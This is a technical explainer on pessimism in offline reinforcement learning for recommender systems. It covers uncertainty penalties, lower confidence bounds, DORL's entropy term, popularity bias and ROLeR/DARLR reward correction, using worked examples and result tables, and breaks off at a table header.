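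Their other test examined exploitation directly. The researchers trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' simulated actions in the real physics simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and true error for four of the measures. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the errors perfectly.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
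|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two copies' averages | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Divergence of one copy from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, the square root of the sum in the earlier example, did best by a small margin. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, all three useful measures became much less reliable for the policies that exploited the model. This is a problem for pessimism in general, because a penalty has to work on these policies.

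Penalizing the largest predicted variance worked almost as well as penalizing disagreement, but there is good reason to doubt that this carries over to recommenders. The simulated robots obey deterministic physics, so a large predicted variance can only come from the model's failure to fit. People's responses to videos vary a great deal for reasons that are missing from the model's inputs, so a user model's predicted variance may mostly reflect noise.

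The MOPO experiments have the same limitation. Yu and colleagues used logs of HalfCheetah running to train policies to make it jump while running. The average return was 4,017 with a penalty based on predicted variance, 3,577 with one based on ensemble disagreement, and 3,819 with one based on the model's true error. Without a penalty, the average was −981, and results varied widely between runs. Having a penalty therefore mattered much more than whether it used variance or disagreement.

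Disagreement among copies of a model can understate uncertainty when the copies are too similar. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which each member of an ensemble of value estimates was trained on a separate part of the data. The members still differed very little, so the ensemble underestimated its uncertainty.

Another approach is to measure distance from the logged data. The Riemannian paper learns a distance measure, while *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance between a user and the most similar users in the logs. Distance does not depend on disagreement between the copies, but it is only a rough guide to error. Lu and colleagues found that successful penalties could assign high certainty to points far from the data, because a model sometimes generalizes well to them.

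### Cut-offs, short rollouts and cautious critics

MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. If the model's uncertainty about an action exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to a dead-end state with a large negative reward. Lu and colleagues explain that, in practice, MOReL measures uncertainty by the largest difference between the predictions of any two models in the ensemble.

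In the 1,000-video example, a cut-off at a standard deviation of 0.2 would exclude all 100 rare videos and leave the popular ones unpenalized. Errors on rare videos, however large, could then not mislead the policy, but the policy would also never recommend a rare video truly worth 0.8. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar situations, which may matter in a long session where one unusual recommendation leads to several good ones.

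Short rollouts limit how far an early error can push the simulation into unrealistic states. MOPO starts each simulation from a logged state and usually runs it for only one or five steps, relying on the critic to estimate the rest of the return. However, short rollouts don't correct errors in the first prediction. If the model overrates a rare video by 0.75, the policy has just as much incentive to recommend it in a one-step simulation, so a penalty is still needed. Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts usually gave better results if the penalty was also larger.

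COMBO does not estimate uncertainty. Its critic learns from both logged and simulated data, and training lowers the estimated value of simulated states and actions that look unlike those in the logs. Methods of this kind have reportedly outperformed uncertainty penalties, but Lu and colleagues note that the reason is unclear. The uncertainty estimates may have been poor, the implementations may have differed, or penalizing the reward may itself be too limited.

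Pessimism can also work without a user model. BCQ learns which actions are likely in the logs and restricts the policy to those. CQL lets the policy consider any action but lowers the estimated value of actions not in the logs. With either method, the policy has no user-model errors to exploit, but the value estimates can still be wrong.

BCQ and CQL both did poorly in the DORL experiments, where they were among the model-free methods with very short sessions. BCQ's sessions on KuaiRec had an average length of 3.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000, and CQL's on KuaiRand lasted 9.000, also with no variation. The categories of the recommended videos determine when a session ends in these test environments, so each policy was probably showing nearly everyone the same sequence of videos, or at least the same pattern of categories. Staying close to the logs evidently did not make the policies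 personal or varied.

### Pessimistic reward models for single recommendations

A recommender that ignores the rest of the session can apply pessimism more simply, by ranking items on a cautious estimate of their immediate reward. *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (Jeunen and Goethals, 2022) uses Bayesian ridge regression to make this estimate. The method starts with a prior distribution over each feature's effect on the reward and updates it with the logs. The resulting posterior distribution gives an exact formula for both the prediction and its uncertainty.

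Let *x* be the features of a user-item pair and let the rows of the matrix *X* be the features of the logged pairs. With σ for the noise in the responses and α for the strength of the prior, the cautious score is

$$x^\top\hat\theta \;-\; \lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{x^\top (X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}x}$$

The first term is the prediction, and θ̂ holds the estimated weights of the features. The square root is large when the logs contain few pairs like *x*, and it shrinks toward zero as such pairs accumulate. Noise affects the score only through the precision of the estimate, so a divisive item with plenty of data receives almost no penalty. Statisticians call this score a *lower confidence bound*.

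Suppose one product has 4 clicks from 5 views and another has 5,000 from 10,000. Treat each product as a single feature, with σ = 0.5, α = 1 and λ = 1:

| Estimate | 4 clicks from 5 views | 5,000 clicks from 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate in the logs | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Posterior mean | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.46 | 0.495 |

The prior lowers the first product's estimate, but not enough to change the ranking. Only the lower confidence bound ranks the well-known product first.

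Jeunen and Goethals compared these ways of choosing items in a range of simulated shopping environments. The logging policies recommended products in proportion to how often the user had viewed them, sometimes with random products mixed in. A product that a user had never viewed might therefore have no chance of appearing in the logs, which inverse propensity scoring cannot handle. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, Jeunen and Goethals tuned how pessimistic the lower bounds were.

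Lower confidence bounds led to significantly better recommendations across the environments. The gains were largest when the logging policy was less random, training data were scarcer and there were more items to choose from. The optimizer's curse should be worst under these conditions, which supports the explanation that pessimism works by counteracting it. Each choice in these simulations had only an immediate reward, so the results do not show how pessimism affects boredom or session length.

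*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) notes that the exact formula also requires a known prior and is available only for certain kinds of model. DeepFM, the usual user model, is not one of them. The paper extends pessimism from single items to ranked lists and compares several ways of constructing the lower bounds. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, derives a training objective for rankings that guarantees performance no worse than the logging policy's, even with sparse feedback.

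### Choosing λ without live feedback

The right λ depends on how far the uncertainty estimate is from the true error. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if the estimate is too low and a smaller one if it is too high, but an offline researcher usually doesn't know which is the case.

In published experiments, researchers tend to choose the penalty weight, λ, by measuring performance in the test environment. For most of its robot datasets, the MOPO paper tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 with rollouts of one and five steps and reported the combination with the best final performance in the real simulator. Gao and colleagues tuned DORL in the two test environments, trying 11 values from 0.001 to 100 for the uncertainty penalty, together with 11 for another term. A company with only its logs could not use either procedure. The best test score among 121 combinations is also probably inflated a little by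 luck, which is a mild form of the optimizer's curse.

The chosen values of λ were 0.05 on KuaiRec and 0.01 on KuaiRand. The reward on KuaiRand is a click, which has a variance of at most 0.25. If the predicted variances are roughly right, the penalty there lowers a predicted reward by at most 0.0025. If the MOPO baseline used a similar λ, such a small penalty would explain why its reward per step on KuaiRand was so close to that of the unpenalized policy.

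The right value of λ also depends on the uncertainty measure *u* that it multiplies. In the 1,000-video example, if *u* is the standard deviation, a λ of 2.5 subtracts 0.75 from a rare video's score and 0.125 from a popular one's. If *u* is the variance, subtracting 0.75 from a rare video's score requires a λ of about 8.3, which subtracts only 0.02 from a popular one's. Using the variance therefore concentrates the penalty on the most uncertain items.

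λ may need less tuning than these differences suggest. Lu and colleagues used a single setting for all environments and improved by 43% on an earlier method that had used a grid search. But those environments were all simulated robots, and recommendation datasets differ in their rewards as well as their users.

A platform that shows some items at random can do better by comparing the model's predictions with the average responses to those items and raising λ until the penalty covers nearly all the errors. Each item needs enough random views to give a reliable average, and rare items should count as much as popular ones. This comparison would reveal the error on the niche video, but not errors about boredom.

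If λ is too small, the policy still favors items with little data, and its simulated return keeps rising during training while its true return stalls or falls. Offline researchers cannot observe the true return, so the most useful warning sign is the average uncertainty of the items the policy recommends. If that is much higher than the average in the logs, the policy's return depends heavily on predictions that the data barely support.

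If λ is too large, the uncertainty penalty outweighs the predicted watch ratio. With λ = 20, a video with a predicted watch ratio of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.2, while one with a prediction of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores −0.4. The policy picks the first video, despite its lower predicted watch ratio, because its prediction is less uncertain.

Negative scores cause a further problem if simulated users can leave. If every recommendation scores −0.4, a session has a higher penalized return when it ends after three steps than after thirty, so the policy can raise its return by driving users away. Researchers can prevent this by adding a constant that keeps every reward positive. The policy will still favor the items with the most data, which are usually the ones the old recommender showed most often.

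## Countering the concentration on popular items that the penalty causes

An uncertainty penalty steers a policy away from items with little data. These are mostly items that the old recommender rarely showed, so the penalty tends to favor items that were already popular. Popular items or categories then gain still more exposure at the expense of the rest, which researchers call the *Matthew effect*. Gao and colleagues designed DORL to keep the penalty but counteract this effect.

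### Why uncertainty tracks rarity

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If watch ratios for a video have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.06 after 25 views and 0.003 after 10,000.

Suppose a new video has a true average of 0.60 and 25 views, an old one has a true average of 0.55 and 10,000 views, and both estimates are exactly right. After a penalty of one standard error, the new video scores 0.54 and the old one 0.547, so the policy shows the old one. With 100 views, the new video would score 0.57 and be shown instead. But the policy never shows it, so it never gets those views, and the next logs contain even more data on the old video.

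*Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, a 2026 paper on simulated shoppers, shows a similar loop. One brand of make-up remover wipes received slightly more exposure for two rounds, after which the recommender treated it normally. Its lead in total likes over the same brand in a run without the boost kept growing after the boost ended. If the boost had had no lasting effect, the lead would have stayed constant.

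An uncertainty penalty adds to a tendency to favor popular items that many recommenders already have. *FairDiff* (2026) compares models that predict a user's next choice and finds that, as training continues, they get better at predicting choices of popular items and worse at predicting choices of unpopular ones.

Another form of pessimism comes from negative samples, the unseen items that researchers label as disliked. Yu and colleagues trained user models on MovieLens with different numbers of negative samples. The models with fewer predicted ratings more accurately, but policies trained on them earned far less reward than the models predicted. Adding negative samples seemed to reduce this overestimation. But negative samples also strengthen popularity bias, so they probably concentrate recommendations on popular items, as an uncertainty penalty does.

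### Measuring the concentration

Gao and colleagues measure the Matthew effect with *majority category domination* (MCD), the share of recommendations that fall in the dominant categories of the training data. The dominant categories are the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the items in the training set. KuaiRec has 12 dominant categories out of 31, and KuaiRand has 13 out of 46.

They then trained MOPO on KuaiRec with increasingly large values of the penalty weight λ, and both the reward per recommendation and the MCD rose. They think a stronger penalty helps the policy identify what users like but narrows its recommendations to a few popular categories, which triggers the exit rule and ends sessions early. The penalty was the largest predicted variance, which need not be higher for rare items, so the rise in MCD is useful evidence that the penalty favors popular categories in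 practice.

A policy that copied the category mix of the training data would have an MCD of about 0.8. A policy that rotated evenly through all categories would have an MCD of 12/31, or 0.39, on KuaiRec and 13/46, or 0.28, on KuaiRand, assuming one category per video. In the main KuaiRec results, MOPO's MCD was 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the same kind of policy without a penalty. The penalty shifted recommendations toward popular categories, but these still received a much smaller share than in the training data.

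A low MCD is not always good, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a reference to keep within a reasonable range rather than a score to minimize. A policy they trained on the true rewards had an MCD of 0.56 on KuaiRec, higher than MOPO's 0.48. A policy that exploits errors on rarely shown videos may have a low MCD because many of those videos belong to unpopular categories. Some of the increase in MCD under MOPO could therefore come from reducing this exploitation.

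MCD also does not measure concentration on individual items. A policy that showed everyone the same few videos from unpopular categories would have an MCD of zero.

### Splitting the error in two

DORL starts from the telescoping lemma's mismatch G(s,a), the user model's overstatement of an item's value. MOPO's theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch everywhere, so Gao and colleagues look for the sources of that mismatch. They split it into an error in the immediate reward and an error in the value of the next state:

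$$|G(s,a)| \le d_1 + \gamma\, d_V$$

$$d_1 = \left|\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}[r]\right| \qquad d_V = \left|\mathbb{E}[V(f(s,a,\hat r))]-\mathbb{E}[V(f(s,a,r))]\right|$$

Here *f* is the state tracker, so the simulated next state can be wrong only if the predicted response is.

Suppose the user model predicts a watch ratio of 1.25 for a video and the true average is 0.5. If the state tracker records 1.25, the policy keeps recommending similar videos and collects a true return of 4.6 from then on. If it had recorded 0.5, the policy would have switched to different videos and collected 5.0. Then d₁ = 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 and d_V = 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11. The actual mismatch is 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.39, because the two errors have opposite signs and the bound adds their absolute values.

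Gao and colleagues argue that an ordinary uncertainty penalty neglects the second part. The penalty concentrates recommendations on popular items, which reduces users' long-term satisfaction, and they say this reduction makes d_V large.

This step is weaker than the rest of the derivation. The two next states in d_V contain the same items and differ only in the recorded response. If another cooking video makes the user leave under the exit rule, she leaves whichever response is recorded, so d_V is zero. Repetition can make a policy much worse without increasing d_V, so the bound does not really explain why a recommender should avoid it.

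### The entropy term

If the logging policy had chosen items uniformly at random and the logs were large enough, both parts of the error could in principle shrink to zero. Gao and colleagues therefore use the logging policy's distance from uniform as a sign of how much the logs leave unknown. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a logging policy π_β, a uniform policy π_u and |A| items, it is

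$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_u) = \sum_a \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{1/|A|} = \log|A| - H(\pi_\beta)$$

H is the entropy, which is high when the logging policy spreads its choices over many items and low when it concentrates on a few. With four equally likely items, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and the divergence is zero. If one item has probability 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the divergence is 1.22.

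The logs don't record the logging policy's probabilities, so DORL estimates them by counting. If the last three recommendations were items 3, 7 and 8, DORL searches all users' logs for places where those three items appear in a row, in any order, and counts which items came next. If the sequence occurs ten times, followed five times by one item, three by another and two by a third, the estimated entropy is 1.03. DORL repeats the calculation for the last item, the last two items and so on, adds up the entropies and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

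Long patterns rarely have enough data for this. KuaiRec's 10,728 training videos form about 206 billion possible sets of three, but its logs contain only 12.5 million interactions, so at least 99.99% of the sets never appear as a sequence. Most of the useful information must come from shorter patterns.

The counting also favors popular items. If a pattern appears *n* times, its estimated entropy cannot exceed log *n*, even if the logging policy chose at random. A video with five logged views can have an estimated entropy of at most 1.6, while one with 5,000 views can reach 8.5. The entropy term can therefore favor states that follow popular videos, which is the opposite of its purpose. Gao and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

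### Why it acts on states

The entropy term depends only on the current state, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every item the policy could recommend next. It influences the policy through the states those items lead to.

Suppose two videos have the same predicted reward, but the scaled entropy is 0.9 in the state after the first and 0.4 in the state after the second. With an entropy weight of 5 and γ = 0.9, the first video leads to a discounted bonus of 4.05 and the second to 1.8. The policy therefore favors the first video by 2.25, which is more than any plausible difference in watch ratios. With a weight of 0.05, the gap is only about 0.02. With γ = 0, the entropy term would not affect the choice.

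Gao and colleagues call this *counterfactual exploration*. It leads the policy to situations in which the old recommender recommended many different items, so the user model was trained on a wider range of responses. Unlike exploration on a live platform, it collects no new data.

### Penalty or bonus

The paper's notation makes the direction of the entropy term confusing. Gao and colleagues define P_E as minus the divergence:

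$$P_E = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_u) = H(\pi_\beta) - \log|A|$$

They then write the combined penalty as P_U + P_E, where P_U is the uncertainty penalty. Subtracting this from the reward would subtract a negative number, so states where the logging policy showed only a few items would earn *more*. Their final formula has the correct sign:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda_1 P_U + \lambda_2 P_E$$

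With P_E = −1.22, this formula lowers the reward, as intended.

The scaling introduces a different problem. P_E as defined is never positive, but the scaled entropy, which we can write as *h*, lies between 0 and 1. With *h* in place of P_E, the last term becomes a bonus:

$$\lambda_2 h = \lambda_2 - \lambda_2(1-h)$$

The first part is a constant reward of λ₂ for every recommendation, and the second is the intended penalty for concentrated states. The constant would not affect which policy is best if all sessions had the same length. But sessions end early when the policy breaks the exit rule, so the policy can collect this reward more times by keeping the session going.

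The bonus also conflicts with the theory, because MOPO's condition requires a penalty large enough to cover the user model's error, and a net bonus cannot do that. The original version, with the divergence as a penalty, could satisfy the condition for a suitable λ₂, but Gao and colleagues do not show that it does. The bound motivates the entropy term, but the theorem does not guarantee that the term works.

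### Results on KuaiRec and KuaiRand

Gao and colleagues compared DORL with three other methods that use a DeepFM user model and an actor-critic policy. MBPO (model-based policy optimization) has no penalty, IPS reweights the logs when fitting the user model, and MOPO penalizes uncertainty.

| Dataset | Method | Cumulative reward | Session length | Reward per step | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
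| KuaiRec | MBPO | 12.0 | 15.6 | 0.770 | 0.362 |
| KuaiRec | IPS | 12.8 | 16.7 | 0.767 | 0.215 |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.4 | 12.8 | 0.892 | 0.479 |
| KuaiRec | DORL | 20.5 | 26.7 | 0.767 | 0.379 |
| KuaiRand | MBPO | 10.9 | 25.3 | 0.431 | 0.306 |
| KuaiRand | IPS | 3.6 | 16.8 | 0.216 | 0.201 |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.9 | 25.0 | 0.437 | 0.343 |
| KuaiRand | DORL | 11.9 | 27.6 | 0.428 | 0.296 |

On KuaiRec, DORL's total reward was 70% higher than MBPO's, entirely because its sessions were 71% longer. On KuaiRand its advantage was only 8%, again because its sessions were longer. DORL's reward per step on KuaiRec was well below MOPO's. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because a video cannot appear twice in a session, so longer sessions have to include some videos the user likes less.

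These figures are averages over 200 rounds of training, so they depend on how quickly a method learns as well as how good its final policy is. If MBPO took longer than DORL to learn to avoid the exit rule, its short early sessions would lower its average even if the final policies were equally good.

### Did more variety cause the improvement?

Gao and colleagues argue that users stay longer with DORL because it recommends a wider variety of videos. The comparison with MOPO supports this, since DORL had a lower MCD and longer sessions on both datasets. But on KuaiRec, DORL's sessions lasted 11 steps longer than MBPO's even though its MCD was slightly higher. IPS had by far the lowest MCD, but its sessions were only about one step longer than MBPO's. A smaller share of popular categories therefore does not explain why DORL's simulated users stayed longer.

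However, MCD can fail to reflect how often categories repeat, which is what the exit rule depends on. A policy can rotate among popular categories without repeating one within the last four recommendations, or it can repeat an unpopular category and end the session immediately. The entropy term may have made DORL change categories more often without changing how many of its recommendations came from popular ones.

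The constant bonus is a simpler explanation. The best entropy weight on KuaiRec was 5, and the average watch ratio was below 0.8. If the scaled entropy averages 0.5, each recommendation receives a bonus of 2.5, about three times the watch ratio. Over a long session with γ = 0.9, the bonus raises the expected return from each state from about 7.7 to 32.7, so an early exit loses about four times as much. Suppose a video would add 0.5 to the immediate reward but raise the chance of an exit by five percentage points. The added risk lowers the expected return by about 0.35 without the bonus, so the video is worth recommending, but by about 1.5 with the bonus, so the policy should avoid it.

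This requires simulated sessions to end when the policy breaks the exit rule, which seems likely, though the DORL paper does not confirm it. On KuaiRand, the best entropy weight was only 0.05, so the bonus was at most 0.05 per recommendation, and DORL's sessions were only slightly longer than MBPO's. The datasets would be expected to differ this way if the bonus were responsible, but MBPO's KuaiRand sessions were already close to the 30-step limit, which left little room for improvement.

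Training MOPO with a constant bonus of 2.5 would show how much the entropy itself contributes, but Gao and colleagues do not report this comparison. They report that a larger entropy weight led to longer sessions and a lower MCD, but they averaged the results over all 11 values of the uncertainty weight, from 0.001 to 100. If the predicted variance is around 0.1, an uncertainty weight of 100 subtracts about 10 from every reward, so the policy gains by ending the session. A large entropy bonus would offset some of this penalty and lengthen sessions even if the entropy contained no useful information.

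The experiments also varied the exit rule's window. Other model-based methods did better than DORL when only the previous recommendation mattered, but DORL did best when the window was longer than three. The paper says that more than ten matches were needed to end a session, which is impossible in such short windows, so "ten" is probably a mistake for "zero". DORL therefore helps most when sessions are hard to sustain, which fits both explanations.

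### Later comparisons

Several later papers include DORL as a baseline, but some provide less new evidence than they appear to. The DORL figures for KuaiRec and KuaiRand in Zhang and colleagues' DARLR paper match those in the original DORL paper, including the spreads, so they are almost certainly copied. The KuaiRand figures for DORL in *Reward Balancing Revisited* also match.

Yu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the DORL paper, ran DORL again in their EasyRL4Rec library. They averaged results over the last quarter of training, which gives slower methods time to catch up. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* tested DORL on computer games from Steam and books from Amazon, in sessions that could last up to 100 steps but ended after too many items from the same category. The table compares DORL with a plain actor-critic policy in these experiments and in the DARLR paper's tests on Coat and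 Yahoo!R3.

| Experiment | Plain reward | DORL reward | Plain length | DORL length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, Yu and colleagues | 25.2 | 22.5 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Coat, Yu and colleagues | 81.8 | 77.0 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| MovieLens, Yu and colleagues | 32.4 | 45.8 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| Coat, Zhang and colleagues | 71.2 | 71.4 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Yahoo!R3, Zhang and colleagues | 64.6 | 66.4 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
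| Steam, *Beyond Static LLM Policies* | 42.2 | 38.3 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Amazon, *Beyond Static LLM Policies* | 35.4 | 33.9 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

DORL had a large advantage only on MovieLens, the one dataset where its sessions were much longer. Its reward per step there was lower, at 2.64 compared with 3.25 for the plain policy. On KuaiRec, the plain policy also learned to keep sessions going for nearly 30 steps, and DORL's original advantage disappeared. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in their results mean little, but it is hard to explain how the plain policy matched DORL's session length if the entropy term is necessary.

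Coverage on KuaiRec was 0.0021 for DORL and 0.0020 for the plain policy. If coverage is the share of test videos that a policy recommended, each policy recommended about seven different videos. DORL scored higher on novelty, a measure of how unpopular the recommended items are, with 3.12 against 2.39, which suggests that it chose less popular videos. However, the plain policy's novelty score is identical to another algorithm's to four decimal places and may be a copying error.

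*Reward Balancing Revisited* has better evidence that diversity terms can help. Its method, R³S, combines DORL's entropy term, which uses the most recent items, with a second entropy term that uses items chosen at random from the whole session. DORL's term has all the weight at the start, but the two have nearly equal weight after a few steps. R³S also replaces DeepFM with a diffusion model, which learns to predict rewards by removing random noise.

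In *Reward Balancing Revisited*, removing both entropy terms lowered the total reward from 14.1 to 11.3 on KuaiRand and from 78.2 to 74.2 on Coat. Every session on Coat lasted 30 steps, so the terms must have improved the recommendations themselves. On KuaiRand, they increased the reward per step by 16% and session length by 7%. A bonus for staying in the session cannot explain these results. The terms may have led the policy to states with more varied data, where the user model was more accurate, as Gao and colleagues intended.

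The gains may depend on the new user model, though. When DeepFM replaced it, the version with both entropy terms earned 12.1 on KuaiRand, barely more than DORL's 11.9. The full method's total varied by about 1.8 on KuaiRand, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied without the entropy terms.

The best entropy weight also seems to vary. In the DARLR experiments, which covered weights from 0.01 to 1, moderate values worked best, whereas DORL used a weight of 5 on KuaiRec. A platform without a test environment would have little basis for choosing between them.

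### Rewarding or requiring variety

*HyCoRec* (2026), a paper on conversational recommenders, lists increasing diversity and removing popularity bias as two common remedies for the Matthew effect. It notes that most work on these remedies ignores the feedback loop between users and the recommender.

A direct way to increase diversity is to reward it. Yu and colleagues tested a method called Intrinsic, which adds an exploration bonus to the reward. On KuaiRec, it had 13 times DORL's coverage (0.0274) and 7% less total reward. If coverage is again the share of test videos, Intrinsic recommended about 91 videos, compared with DORL's seven. For a platform that wants to expose more of its catalog, Intrinsic's tradeoff looks much better than DORL's.

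A platform can also require variety, for example by prohibiting the policy from choosing a category that appeared in the last four recommendations. On KuaiRec, this would prevent early exits as long as suitable videos remained. At DORL's reward per step, 30 recommendations would earn 23.0, compared with DORL's 20.5. MOPO with this rule would be an informative baseline, because it could keep its uncertainty penalty without having to learn the exit rule.

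Such a rule works so well in the test environment because it matches the environment's definition of boredom. Real users may be happy with two cooking videos in a row, or tire of a theme that the category labels don't capture. A category rule also doesn't make the policy recommend rare items, because the policy can satisfy the rule with the most popular video in each category.

### Correcting for popularity

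Popularity corrections are meant to evaluate rarely shown items fairly. Suppose two videos have the same click rate, but the old recommender showed one of them nine times as often. That video will have nine times as many clicks in the log, which gives it an advantage if a policy learns directly from logged clicks. Inverse propensity scoring removes this advantage.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live video recommender that learned from its logs with a correction of this kind. The correction nearly tripled the number of candidate videos from outside the historically top-ranked ones. A further adjustment, which accounted for the system showing several videos at once, increased watch time by 0.85%. Both results come from a policy trained without a user model, and according to the survey, the experiment did not isolate any benefit from planning over time.

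Removing popularity bias does not guarantee variety. In a simulation with a uniform logging policy and one clearly best item, the same correction led the learned policy to choose that item almost every time. The version adjusted for showing several items also gave the second-best item a substantial probability.

When a policy is trained on a user model, the main danger of correcting for popularity is that it brings back the errors that pessimism was meant to prevent. IPS had the lowest MCD on KuaiRand, but its reward per step was half that of MBPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low reward to the high variance of IPS's weights, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to too much exploration. These may be the same problem, because a few heavily weighted responses can give some rare videos very high predicted rewards, which leads the policy to recommend them. A correction for popularity therefore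 still needs some protection against uncertain predictions. The most direct way to reduce that uncertainty for rare items is to show them to a small random sample of users.

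## Improving the reward estimates

An uncertainty penalty protects the policy from overestimated rewards, but it also ranks good items with little data too low. In the 1,000-video catalog with λ = 2.5, a rare video with a true reward of 0.8 outscores the best popular one only about one time in nineteen. If a better user model cut the standard deviation of the errors on rare videos from 0.3 to 0.1, the penalty would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, and the rare video would outscore the best popular one a little more than half the time. Better estimates raise the scores of underrated items and lower those of overrated ones, whereas a penalty can only lower scores.

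In the ROLeR paper, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues argue that neither caution nor exploration helps much if the reward estimates are wrong, and that researchers should fix the user model before designing elaborate policies. They found that DORL's user model made large errors at every level of reward on KuaiRec.

### Borrowing responses from similar users

ROLeR assumes that people with similar tastes respond similarly to the same item. It describes each user by their past responses, or by the embedding that the user model learned for them, and finds the *k* users with the closest descriptions. The estimated reward for user *u* and item *i* is the average over these neighbors, and their average distance from *u* serves as the uncertainty:

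$$\tilde r_u(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u'\in \text{kNN}(u)} r_{u'}(i) \qquad\qquad \tilde P_U(u)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u'\in \text{kNN}(u)} d(u,u')$$

The distance *d* is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for two users with the same pattern of responses. The policy then trains on

$$r = \tilde r_u(i)\,\bigl(1-\tilde P_U(u)\bigr)+\lambda_E P_E$$

where P_E is DORL's entropy term. Suppose DeepFM predicts a watch ratio of 1.25 for a rare video, but the user's five nearest neighbors watched 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of it. The new estimate is 0.5. If the average distance is 0.2, the reward before the entropy term is 0.4.

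Averaging over ten neighbors cuts the standard deviation of the errors by about two thirds if the errors for different users are independent. But if the logs inflate a video's estimated reward for every user, the neighbors' average is just as inflated. The viewers of the niche video were mostly fans, so a non-fan's neighbors who watched it may well be fans too. Sparse logs also leave few neighbors to average over. In KuaiRand's training data, a typical group of 200 users contains only one or two who saw a given video.

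Oddly, the distance in the published formula for the uncertainty term depends on the user but not on the item. Multiplying all of one user's rewards by 0.8 leaves their order unchanged, so the term cannot move the policy from a rarely watched video to a well-known one. It can only change how much the rewards count relative to the entropy term, and how much each user counts in training.

### The bound and its smoothness assumption

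ROLeR's designers prove a limit on the gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value, V\*. The proof assumes that estimated values change smoothly. Let Q(s,a) be the estimated value of recommending item *a* in state *s*, after one update. For any two state-item pairs,

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a')|\ \le\ L\cdot d\bigl[(s,a),(s',a')\bigr]$$

With L = 2, for example, two pairs at a distance of 0.1 can differ in value by at most 0.2. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

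$$|V_{\hat\pi}-V^*|\ \le\ \frac{2\,(L\,d_m+Q_m\,\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}\ln\frac{2C}{\delta}}$$

Here d_m is the largest distance between any pair and one of its chosen neighbors, Q_m is the largest possible value, and C is the number of clusters the data could form.

The bound can be too loose to be informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy's total reward can exceed 10, so the loss cannot exceed 10 either. With L = 1, d_m = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and 50 neighbors, the distance term adds 4 to the bound, and the sampling term adds about 38 even with a single cluster, for a total of about 42. Bringing the sampling term below 1 would take about 74,000 neighbors, more than the number of users in any of the four datasets.

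As the bound correctly shows, a larger *k* reduces the sampling error but brings in more distant neighbors. The proof also assumes that the neighbors' responses are right on average, and exposure bias violates this assumption.

### Updating the estimates during training

ROLeR computes its reward estimates once, whereas Zhang and colleagues' DARLR revises them while the policy trains. Before each recommendation, a second reinforcement learning agent, the *selector*, chooses a set of reference users one at a time. Its state includes the recommender's current state and the predicted responses of the user and the reference users already selected. DARLR then replaces the estimated reward for the recommended item with the average of the reference users' current estimates.

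For each pick, the selector's own reward is

$$r^{\text{sel}}=\hat r+\lambda_s\, r_s+\lambda_d\, r_d$$

The term r_s is the similarity between the selected user and the current one. The term r_d is the selected user's average dissimilarity from the reference users already in the set, so it discourages near-duplicates. The uncertainty penalty uses the same two quantities:

$$P_U'=\frac{|\hat r-\hat r_{\text{previous}}|}{r_s+r_d}$$

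If an estimate moves from 0.9 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.3 when the similarity and diversity add up to 1, and 0.6 when they add up to 0.5. A large revision is therefore penalized less when the reference users seem representative.

This penalty measures whether an estimate has settled, not whether it is correct. If every reference user has the same inflated estimate of 0.92 for the niche video, the average stays at 0.92 and the penalty is zero. Repeated averaging can also make the estimates for similar users converge, which erases real differences between them along with the noise. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that on KuaiRec and Coat, DARLR's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of DORL or ROLeR throughout training.

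### How close the policies come to one trained on true rewards

Both papers include a reference policy trained with the same actor-critic algorithm on the test environment's own rewards. The spread is probably variation between rounds of training.

| Policy | KuaiRec cumulative reward | Reward per step | Session length | MCD | KuaiRand cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
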